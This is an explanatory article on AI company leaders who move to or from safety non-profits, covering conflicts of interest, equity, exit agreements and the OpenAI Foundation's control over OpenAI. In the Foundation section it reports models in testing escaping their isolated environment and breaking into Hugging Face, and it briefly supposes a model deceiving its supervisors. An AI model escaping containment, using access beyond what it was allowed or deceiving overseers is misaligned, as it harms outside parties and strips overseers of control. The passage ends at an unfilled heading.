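# AI company leaders who move between commercial firms and safety non-profits: conflicts of interest, independence and continuity

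## AI companies, safety non-profits and the routes between them

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Much of this work happens at AI companies and safety non-profits. AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop or sell AI systems for revenue. Safety non-profits have no owners, and their stated purpose is to reduce harm from AI through research, evaluation, advocacy or grants. Some leaders (founders, chief executives, board members and heads of major teams) have moved from one kind of organisation to the other, and some hold posts in both.

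These moves attract attention because many safety non-profits evaluate the companies or campaign for laws to regulate them. A leader who comes from a company knows things that outsiders do not, but may still own shares in it or be obliged to keep quiet about it. Either can create a conflict of interest, because it could sway the leader's judgement at the non-profit.

### The organisational forms

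In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. Many American companies register in Delaware, where the traditional corporation focuses on "ultimately promoting stockholder value", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022). In a young company, the influential shareholders are often venture capital firms. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual deal, in which investors put in money in exchange for preferred shares, which carry extra rights, and board seats, which give them a say over senior appointments, budgets and any sale of the business. Founders can end up owning very little, as at NetScaler, one of the paper's examples, where one venture firm came to own 60% and the founder 3%.

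A public benefit corporation is still a for-profit company with shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its founding certificate. Any informed and disinterested decision meets this duty, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve of it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not the people the public benefit is supposed to help. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report on its public benefit to stockholders at least every two years, but need not publish the report. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict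 of interest when weighing profit against public benefit, unless it would do so in an ordinary company.

A charity's board must pursue its stated purpose, and the charity cannot pay out a surplus to the people who run it. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities. Because a charity has no equity (shares or rights to shares), a leader who moves to one from a company gives up the chance to earn new equity in the job but may keep shares in the old company.

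At OpenAI, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Foundation received a stake of roughly 26%, worth about $130 billion, when the company restructured in October 2025. It controls the company through a separate power to appoint and remove board members. CSET called it an open question whether the Foundation would use that power if profit conflicted with the mission. Doing so could reduce the value of the Foundation's own holdings. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that these stood at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, all of it in OpenAI equity or rights to more.

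### What safety non-profits do, and who pays

Research non-profits such as Redwood Research study how to control AI systems or understand what goes on inside them. Outside evaluators test a company's models or audit its safety practices. Advocacy groups press governments and the public for rules. Grant-makers fund these groups, and the best known of them, Open Philanthropy, is now called Coefficient Giving.

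Philanthropy pays for most of this work, and some evaluators also earn fees from the companies whose models they test. The OpenAI Foundation has recently become a large donor. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the Foundation's tax filing, and over the eight months to December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grant commitments. Those totals cover all its giving, not only AI safety. The 2025 grants came to about one four-thousandth of the Foundation's assets at the end of that year, so it could give far more. Any safety non-profit that accepts such a grant depends indirectly on the value of OpenAI's shares.

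### Five routes

People and teams get from one sector to the other in five ways:

- A leader leaves a company for a non-profit, as Connor Leahy did from the start-up Conjecture and Miles Brundage from OpenAI.
- A leader leaves a non-profit or a funder for a company, as when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, later joined Anthropic.
- Someone holds both roles at once, like Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project and sits on the board of a company, Apollo Research.
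- A non-profit team becomes a business, as Apollo Research did in January 2026.
- Someone moves between the arms of one group, as the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba did in going from the company to the OpenAI Foundation.

In Apollo's case, the staff stayed together while the organisation changed from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation. Apollo had been an outside evaluator under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a project. In announcing the change, Apollo Research (2026) argued that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. The new corporation raised money from investors and bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price assessed by an outside firm it had hired. It still evaluates the leading companies' models. It is also building tools to monitor AI coding agents, which it plans to sell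 first to leading agent developers.

An evaluator may go easy on its customers. Apollo's main safeguard is two "mission seats" on its board, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. Kokotajlo took the first seat when the board had three members. The second will be created only once the board grows to six, so a lone mission director can be outvoted, and the announcement mentions no veto. Luthien, another safety non-profit that is becoming a public benefit corporation, has written a similar seat into its charter but has put off filling it. In the meantime, its founders hold shares with seven times the usual votes.

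### From 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". It defines artificial general intelligence as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it added a for-profit business under the non-profit's control, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Two years later, a group of its employees left and founded Anthropic. They were reportedly worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without sufficient safeguards (Fortune, 2025). They responded to a safety dispute by starting a second company, so safety and commerce are not necessarily opposed.

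The non-profit's control was tested in November 2023. On the 17th the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within three days, by Fan and Nguyen's account, nearly 670 of about 700 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, unless Altman returned and the board resigned. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, and he returned on the 22nd. Three of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, gave up their seats.

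In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling AI more capable than people, both resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. TIME reports that Leike accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. OpenAI was also criticised that month for exit paperwork that had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company or forfeit equity they had already earned. OpenAI replied that it had never enforced the terms and would drop them. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had lost much of its research staff on the safety of general AI to resignations. Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, so neither team leader moved to a non-profit.

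OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and Apollo made its own change three months later. The most prominent departures of 2026 were to other commercial firms. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) lists several from Google. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, went to Anthropic in June, and Jeff Dean, the long-serving chief scientist, left in August to launch a start-up with three colleagues.

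### Why both sectors draw on the same people

Nolan notes that only a relatively small group of researchers and engineers has the experience to train and improve the most capable models. Safety work calls on many of the same skills. An evaluator testing whether a model will deceive its users has to know how developers train such models, how to get the best performance out of them and how they tend to fail, and most people learn this at the companies. Among outside observers, Fan and Nguyen write of "the insular world" of the start-ups that build large models, linked by overlapping investors, and Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe an "insular development ecosystem".

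AI companies and safety non-profits also share a training route for newcomers. MATS, a fellowship in AI safety research, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in the summer of 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. The mentors came from Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and non-profits including Redwood Research, so a fellow might train under a company employee and then take a job at a non-profit, or the reverse. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a 2024 survey, three earlier graduates described their work as advancing AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model.

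Many people who fear advanced AI think the best place to make it safe is inside a company that builds it, while many others with the same fear think joining such a company makes matters worse. People who change their minds about this often switch employers.

### How many people, and where they go

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, posted in September 2025, is the best available count of the field. It puts the total at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. A similar count in 2022 found 400. The author listed every organisation they could find, 70 technical and 49 non-technical, and estimated each one's staff from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. They describe the final number for each as "an intuitive guess".

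One reader noticed that the non-profit Apart Research was entered twice, with 10 people and with 40, and the author agreed to remove the duplicate. Most of the other complaints were about people left out. A reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, against 30 in the data, and a commenter on the version of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* posted to the Effective Altruism Forum thought it missed dozens of organisations. Another pointed out that the estimates for past years had risen with each revision and inferred that the current figure might be 50 to 100% too low. That inference is less secure than it looks, because part of the rise came from a change of method. The new model gives each organisation its present headcount for every year since its founding, which inflates the early years. This also makes growth look slower than it was, so the reported 21% a year for technical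 staff is probably an underestimate. One or two thousand people still seems a safe rough estimate of the field's size.

This count classifies people by what they work on, regardless of employer. It includes safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as charities, so it does not measure the size of the non-profit sector. The whole field is still tiny compared with the industry. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reckoned that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Zeki Data, a British firm whose figures Nolan reports, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies in August 2026, about 35 for every technical safety worker in the 2025 count.

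Zeki's data also come closest to showing where company staff go. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the preceding twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40%, which would include any who joined a safety non-profit, went elsewhere. An earlier report by the investment firm SignalFire, which Fortune covered in 2025, found that DeepMind kept 78% of its staff, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%, but these rates don't show where the rest went.

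Zeki excludes managers and executives from its data, and no public dataset follows founders, chief executives or board members between AI companies and safety non-profits. Evidence about leaders' moves comes from individual cases, mostly those that made the news because the person was famous or left after a quarrel. These cases can show how a move works and what can go wrong with it, but not what share of moves go wrong, because nobody has counted the moves that went unreported.

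## Leaving an AI company to lead a safety non-profit

When a leader resigns from an AI company, their employment there ends, but their other ties to the company are often left unsettled. How much any remaining ties matter depends on the new job. Someone who audits their old company needs to have fewer ties to it than someone who campaigns for a law that covers every AI company.

A strict test of whether a leader has left an AI company would require that they hold no post or vote there, no longer gain when it does well, and are legally free to criticise it. It would also require that their new organisation needs nothing from the company, such as money or access to its models, because needing a company's cooperation can keep a critic quiet as effectively as a contract can. Outsiders can usually check whether the leader still has a post or vote. Financial interests and legal restrictions are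 harder to check, because shareholdings in private companies and exit agreements seldom become public.

### Connor Leahy and the end of Conjecture

Leahy first became known through EleutherAI, a volunteer group he co-founded in 2020 that built some of the earliest openly available large language models. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, he started the company in March 2022 with Sid Black, another EleutherAI founder, and Gabriel Alfour. Its purpose was alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Leahy later said he founded it partly because volunteers could not keep up difficult safety research for long, according to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a digest of his interviews and essays.

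Conjecture was still a commercial start-up with investors to satisfy. Its launch notice, *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup*, listed the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, the venture investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Its main research programme, cognitive emulation, aimed to build AI that reasoned in limited, human-like steps that a user could inspect. Conjecture hoped customers would pay for AI that behaved predictably, even if it was worse than a leading chatbot at some creative tasks.

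That plan failed. Conjecture was short of funding and faced commercial competition, and it turned to a product in 2025. In March 2026, Leahy published a retrospective announcing that the project was ending. He was joining ControlAI as its US director. The advocacy group wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leahy said he chose policy work because better technology would not be enough without institutions able to govern it.

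Leahy changed employers abruptly, but his work changed much less. In March 2023, a year into running Conjecture, he had signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. By that October he was working with ControlAI to press for a pause ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit, and he later advised the group. He therefore spent almost two and a half years helping a campaign to restrict AI companies while he was chief executive of one.

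### Did Leahy co-found ControlAI?

ControlAI's own pages suggest that Leahy did not co-found the organisation, though some accounts call him a co-founder. The staff biography *Andrea Miotti* describes Miotti as "the founder and CEO", and *About Us* gives nobody else on the team the title of founder. Leahy's biography, *Connor Leahy*, lists EleutherAI and Conjecture as the organisations he founded.

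ControlAI advertises Leahy's years at Conjecture in that same biography, so it is not hiding his link to an AI company, even though a campaign group might have a motive to play down a founder who ran one. It seems more likely that Miotti founded ControlAI and Leahy was an early collaborator and adviser who joined the staff in 2026.

Conjecture and ControlAI have been close from the start. Miotti was Conjecture's head of strategy and governance before founding ControlAI, according to Wikipedia's *Draft:ControlAI*, an entry still awaiting review. Adam Shimi, one of Conjecture's first employees, ran its 2022 programme for training new alignment researchers and later became a policy researcher at ControlAI. In 2024 Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Shimi and Chris Scammell wrote *The Compendium*, a long argument about the danger of extinction from AI. With Leahy's arrival, at least three people have moved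 from Conjecture to ControlAI, including the heads of both organisations.

This makes ControlAI look more like an offshoot of Conjecture's policy work than an unrelated group that happened to hire its chief executive. That isn't improper, but when the two agree, their views shouldn't be counted as independent opinions.

### Whether Conjecture's interests shaped the campaign

While Leahy held both roles, a sceptic could have attributed his campaigning to commercial interest, since start-ups sometimes ask for rules that would hurt their bigger rivals. In 2023 he proposed capping the computing power that a developer could use to train a model. A cap would have affected the companies training the largest models most, and Conjecture was a small competitor whose selling point was AI with known limits.

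But Conjecture also built language models, which it described as state of the art, so a low enough cap on computing power might have hindered it too. Leahy's views after the company closed are better evidence. If commercial advantage had been driving them, they should have softened once he had no company to protect. Instead, by 2026 he was calling for a monitored international ban on superintelligence, a larger demand than a cap. People tend to stand by positions they have taken in public, so the company may have influenced him, but the commercial explanation now has little support.

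It is less clear how completely Leahy has left Conjecture. Neither his ControlAI biography nor *Our Story* mentions whether he still owns shares or has any remaining duty there. *Our Story* had also not been updated to reflect the closure by June 2026, three months after the retrospective, and still described a dedicated team building AI systems for customers. If the company is winding down, any shares are probably worth little, but they could regain some value if a buyer, which might well be another AI company, wanted its software. A brief statement from Leahy would clarify whether he retains any shares or duties.

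### What a closure does for a critic

A chief executive has duties to the company and its investors, and has to think about customers, recruits and the next round of fundraising. Most of those pressures end when the company closes. Leahy no longer has to worry that a remark about the industry will cost Conjecture a contract. His former investors Friedman and Gross both joined Meta in 2025, one of the companies a ban on superintelligence would restrict. There is no sign that either has tried to influence him, and they have little means of doing so now that he has no start-up for them to fund.

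Leahy can also speak freely because he has never worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the companies he criticises most, and so has no exit agreement with any of them. He knows how to build language models and how investors treat a safety start-up, but because he has not worked at the leading companies, he knows only roughly as much about their private decisions as other well-informed outsiders do.

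ControlAI does not need the companies' cooperation either, so Leahy's move raises almost no concern on the fourth part of the test. An evaluator has to ask a company for access to an unreleased model, but ControlAI can lobby legislators and persuade the public without the companies' goodwill. ControlAI reports that it has briefed more than 100 members of the US Congress and congressional staff since mid-2025. It is a non-profit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a kind of non-profit that, unlike an ordinary charity, can make lobbying its main activity. Its entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register lists donations as its main source of income for February to December 2025.

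Leaving a company because it has ended is weaker evidence of conviction than giving up a thriving business to campaign against the industry. Leahy's business was failing, so his move alone shows little about what he would have sacrificed. His earlier campaigning is better evidence, since he took those positions when they could still have driven away Conjecture's investors and customers.

### Miles Brundage and the freedom to publish

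Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after six years, while the company was growing fast. He had most recently been senior adviser on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI closed the team he had advised.

He gave several reasons in a farewell essay. He had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. The company had become so prominent, and reviewed its employees' writing from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he thought important. He also wanted to be less biased, because he thought it difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working for it.

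Brundage's departure was not quite a resignation in protest, though people often group it with the protest resignations of the same year. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for artificial general intelligence, and that the world was not ready either, but he added that he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. His complaint was about being an insider, and it would have applied to some degree at any large AI company.

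Daniel Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI when he left six months before Brundage. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement even though he expected this to cost him his equity. OpenAI had promised to drop those terms by the time Brundage left, so Brundage did not face the same choice. Like nearly all former employees, he would still have had to protect the company's confidential information. It is unclear whether Brundage still owns OpenAI equity.

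A leader who leaves after a dispute usually has something specific to say and a strong motive to say it. Readers learn what the dispute was about, but must allow that the critic may be settling a score or remembering events in a self-flattering way. Someone who leaves on good terms is easier to trust in this respect, but could lose friendships and invitations by criticizing the company. OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models for whatever he did next. He wrote that he had not decided whether to accept, since doing so might compromise his independence or other people's belief in it.

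Brundage left OpenAI on good terms but still criticized it publicly. In March 2025 the company published an account of its approach to safety that treated its cautious, staged release of the GPT-2 model in 2019 as the product of an outdated way of thinking. Brundage, who had worked on that release, accused OpenAI of rewriting history and argued that the caution had been reasonable given what people knew at the time. His response is a good example of what a former insider can add, because other critics could have disputed OpenAI's reasoning but few had the first-hand knowledge to dispute its account of the past.

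### The founding of AVERI

In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits of the leading AI companies. Fortune reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. AVERI works on what auditors should examine, how much access they need and who might require companies to hire them, but it does not plan to carry out most of the audits itself. Its first big paper, with co-authors from many organisations, proposed a scale of assurance levels, from limited checks on a company to far more intrusive ones.

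Brundage told Fortune he learned at OpenAI that companies were working out the norms of outside testing by themselves, and that nobody was forcing them to use independent experts. AVERI addresses this problem, which he had seen from inside the company. It launched fifteen months after he left, which gave some separation between the two jobs.

AVERI needs more from AI companies than ControlAI does. It has its own rules on company money, but it also needs companies' cooperation. Until a law or an insurer demands audits, they can happen only if companies agree to them, so an institute hoping to arrange trial audits has a reason not to antagonise those companies. A critic could fairly say that Brundage is free of OpenAI's publication review but now needs its goodwill. He can ask governments, insurers and large customers to make audits compulsory, and each success would make that goodwill matter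 less. His criticism over GPT-2 came before AVERI existed, so it does not show how freely he will speak as its head. A public dispute between AVERI and a company taking part in one of its trials would be a much better test.

### Geoffrey Irving's route through government

In 2018, while at OpenAI, Irving was the lead author of *AI safety via debate*, which proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person could judge answers too difficult to check directly. One of his co-authors, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. Irving then led alignment research at Google DeepMind. By early 2024 he was a research director at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and he later became its chief scientist. In May 2026 he announced a new non-profit for alignment research.

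Irving spent about two years in government after leaving DeepMind, a gap that someone who starts a non-profit the week after resigning does not have. The gap matters because knowledge of a company's unreleased models and plans goes out of date quickly in this industry, and loyalties to a particular team fade quickly too. Irving's DeepMind pay may have included shares in its parent company, Alphabet, and it is unclear whether he kept any. He could have sold them easily because Alphabet is publicly traded, whereas someone leaving OpenAI in 2024 could sell only when the company allowed it.

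Government service, however, brings its own obligations. British civil servants must be politically impartial and may not release official information without permission, and their duty of confidentiality continues after they leave. A chief scientist at the institute could publish research and test results, but could not have campaigned against the government's AI policy as Leahy did. The institute also tested companies' models under voluntary agreements, which gave its staff access to confidential material from several competitors. Someone who moves from DeepMind to a charity by way of the institute may therefore have to keep the secrets of most of the leading AI companies, rather than only DeepMind's.

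A government body is not completely separate from the industry it tests either. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business backed the institute's Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund announced in July 2025, and OpenAI joined later. Companies were therefore helping to pay for the kind of research Irving oversaw. This arrangement is defensible, because alignment research needs money and a public body can pool contributions so that no single company picks the projects. But the institute was also testing those companies' models, and its staff almost certainly knew who was contributing.

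Irving's latest move is to a non-profit, so it is hard to suspect him of what critics of the revolving door usually worry about, an official going easy on companies in the hope of a job with one of them. He has also worked on much the same subject at each employer. For a researcher whose work is mostly technical, freedom to criticise may matter less than freedom to choose problems and publish negative results. The new non-profit can offer both if its funders allow it. If it comes to depend on AI companies for grants or computing power, it will face some of the pressures that Irving's colleagues faced in government, but without a government's authority.

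### Igor Babuschkin's investment firm

Babuschkin co-founded xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and led much of its engineering. He announced on 13 August 2025 that he was leaving to start Babuschkin Ventures, which would support AI safety research and invest in start-ups. He traced the decision to a dinner with Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause. At the dinner, Tegmark showed him a photograph of his own young sons and asked how people could build AI safely enough for children to flourish.

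Babuschkin left an AI company for the sake of safety, but he moved to an investment firm rather than a safety non-profit. An investment firm exists at least partly to make money for its owners. Backing start-ups that build AI systems also gives him new financial interests in the industry, regardless of his stake in xAI. He did not say in his announcement whether he was keeping that stake. A co-founder would normally have had a large one, so the omission matters more for him than for a researcher a few years into the job.

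Babuschkin left xAI on warm terms, praising what he had learned from Musk and comparing himself to a proud parent driving away after dropping a child at college. A month earlier, xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on Musk's social network, X. Babuschkin's farewell contained no criticism of how the company had handled safety. He may have had none, but investors depend on introductions and a reputation for being good to work with, and a public quarrel with someone as prominent as Musk could hurt him as he starts out. His new career therefore gives him a reason to be discreet, even if his contract leaves him free to speak.

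Babuschkin's choice is still defensible, because someone with a founder's wealth can pay for safety research that no grant-maker would fund, without needing permission from an AI company or a philanthropist. He could show that the safety aim is serious by publishing how much the firm gives to research and how much it invests in start-ups. Funding research that turns out badly for xAI, and letting the researchers publish it, would be better evidence of his independence than the firm's legal form.

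## Moving to the non-profit that controls the company: the OpenAI Foundation

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave up research there in March 2026 to work for the OpenAI Foundation. Unlike ControlAI or AVERI, the Foundation has power over the company he left. It appoints OpenAI's directors and owns about a quarter of the business. In September Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board.

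Neither post would count as leaving OpenAI under the strict test, because the Foundation depends on the company for its wealth and much of its information. But that test is better suited to outside critics than to a controlling owner. AVERI can only ask OpenAI to accept an audit, whereas the Foundation can order the company to hold back a model. Whether the posts pass the test matters less than whether people with long ties to OpenAI will use that power when doing so would cost the company money.

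### How the Foundation controls OpenAI

Most of what outsiders know about the Foundation's powers comes from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would not oppose its restructuring. The Foundation's Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation. It can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that this right is not exclusive.

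OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company or issue any other shares that vote on directors. These rights come from the Class N shares, so they don't depend on the size of the Foundation's 26% stake. The Foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken its power to appoint directors.

On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, instead of balancing profit against public benefit as they usually would. A director who voted to delay a dangerous model would therefore have no duty to weigh the lost revenue. However, OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security, as Not For Private Gain (2026) complained in a September review of the agreement. For example, a decision to start training a much larger model could be a safety decision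 or an ordinary commercial one.

The two boards have consisted of nearly the same people. Bret Taylor chairs both, and Sam Altman sits on both. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. According to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026), they joined both boards as the company was considering a stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI features both men's companies as customers on its website.

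The overlap between the boards makes it easy for the Foundation to find out what the company is doing. But if the Foundation's directors want to overrule the company's board, most of them will be overruling a board they also sit on. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, anyone on both boards must take annual training on the separate duties they owe to each, but OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer helps to provide it. OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked what else would protect the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

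### The committee that can stop a release

The Foundation has its most direct power over the company's models through its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, the month Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. At the time, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman, the company's chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it, so he was helping to review his own company's safety decisions.

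The committee is now much stronger, and Altman is no longer on it. It oversees safety in the development and release of models, and can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even if a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend all its board meetings and see the information its directors receive. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter said the restructuring largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The other three members in 2025, including the retired general Paul Nakasone, sat on the company's board.

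The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that the committee has real influence, but it is hard to judge without knowing which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or how much they hurt the company. A company might readily accept a delay of a few days but resist one that gave a competitor a large lead.

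In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a more serious failure. Models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that there was no need to stop it. Halting a release would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during internal testing. The committee might have prevented it by using its authority over development, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told its members about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

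Part of the difficulty may be staffing. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. However, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The Foundation could therefore borrow OpenAI engineers, but they would be checking the work of colleagues they would soon rejoin.

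### Zaremba and the grant-making staff

Most of the company veterans who joined the Foundation's staff in 2026 went to its grant-making side. In March, Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that Zaremba would become head of AI resilience, a programme to help society withstand the risks of AI. Anna Makanju, previously OpenAI's vice president of global impact, would lead work with charities, and Jeff Arnold, an early member of OpenAI, would run operations. Yo Shavit and Bianca Martin reportedly followed from OpenAI in May.

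The Foundation also hired outsiders. Jacob Trefethen came from Coefficient Giving to run the life sciences programme, and the finance chief, Robert Kaiden, had worked at Deloitte and Twitter. But a co-founder of OpenAI now runs the programme most relevant to AI safety. As of September, the Foundation still had no chief executive, who might have brought in a different perspective.

Zaremba had spent more than a decade at OpenAI. He led its early work on robotics and started the team behind what became its reasoning models, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. He therefore knows how OpenAI builds and tests its models, which should help him recognise a weak grant proposal. But he also helped build the systems that his grantees may criticise. People can be fair about their own past work, but a funder would normally want someone less involved in that work to commission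 criticism of it.

Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that OpenAI's early team believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now thinks society also needs independent research, public infrastructure and new kinds of expertise. He compares AI to electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, a national electrical code and independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories. His programme began with four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people.

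The electricity comparison supports independent testing, but it assumes that the technology will keep spreading while society adapts. Heath took the word "resilience" to imply that OpenAI was comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable. An AI company would naturally prefer a safety programme that funds better defences to one that funds campaigns to stop the company building more powerful models. That does not make the programme insincere. Defences against engineered pandemics would be worth having whoever built the most capable AI, and many people with no connection to OpenAI want more money for them. But a group like ControlAI would probably not fit easily into any of the four areas.

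It is unclear whether Zaremba kept his OpenAI shares, which neither Taylor's announcement nor Zaremba's essay mentions. His case matters more than most because a co-founder's stake could be very large and his job includes funding people who might find fault with OpenAI's products. The holdings of Makanju, Arnold, Shavit and Martin are also unclear. Altman took no equity in the restructured company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

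### What the Foundation stands to lose

Even if every member of staff had sold their shares, the Foundation would still have a large financial interest in OpenAI. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. If OpenAI's value changed by 10% and the Foundation kept its shares, the charity's assets would change by

$130 billion × 10% = $13 billion.

In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. A 10% change in the value of its stake would be 13 times that amount, and a fall of less than 0.8% in OpenAI's value would reduce the stake by $1 billion. By September, Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion, so a 10% change would be about $20 billion.

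This calculation understates the Foundation's possible gains. Transformer reports that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI reaches a valuation milestone. After that, the Foundation would gain more from OpenAI's further growth than it would from its original 26% stake alone.

Some critics wanted the Foundation to have a bigger stake. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left it with more than half of the shares. Half of OpenAI was worth $250 billion at October 2025 prices, so with a stake that size the Foundation would have gained or lost $25 billion with every 10% change in OpenAI's value. It would have had much more to give away, but also more reason to protect that value, and no more power to appoint directors than it has now.

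This exposure is awkward for a charity that wants to fund independent testing. If a Foundation grant paid for a test, the tester found that an OpenAI model could deceive the people supervising it, and the published result took 1% off OpenAI's value, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion on its original stake. That is about ten times the first round of grants that Zaremba's programme was finalising in June 2026, which totalled just over $130 million across all four of its areas.

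Owning shares in the company doesn't necessarily mean the Foundation will bury bad results or avoid funding people likely to produce them. Its employees don't receive the charity's investment gains. After a 10% fall in the value of its shares, it would still have had $117 billion, enough to pay for its planned grants many times over, so no programme head would need to cut a budget because of a harsh report. The Foundation could also lose far more from an undiscovered flaw that caused a disaster than from an embarrassing test, so if it expects to hold its shares for decades, it has a good reason to want faults found early.

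A single test result is also unlikely to change OpenAI's value much. The Hugging Face attack was much worse than a bad test result, yet two months after OpenAI disclosed it, critics still valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. This is only weak evidence, because a private company's value usually changes when investors buy or sell its shares, not when bad news appears.

The financial interest is more likely to affect what the Foundation funds. A grant-maker can approve every good proposal it receives and still invite more proposals on child safety than on whether OpenAI should release its next model. Testers can also censor themselves. A small non-profit that gets half its income from the Foundation may give its report a gentler title without being asked.

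The Foundation could guard against this by giving testers several years' funding in advance and letting them publish without its approval. It could also publish how much of the model safety money goes to groups that test OpenAI's models. A programme head who owns OpenAI shares would also have their own money at stake. If they held $500 million in equity, to take an invented figure, a 10% fall would lose them $50 million.

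In the longer run, the Foundation's grants do depend on OpenAI's success. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for AI resilience and life sciences, which was 19% of the value of its stake in OpenAI in October 2025. If OpenAI had then lost half its value, the same promise would have taken 38%. The Foundation can afford to fund OpenAI's critics this year, but it has a financial interest in whether they persuade people to stop buying OpenAI's products.

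### Paul Christiano joins the board

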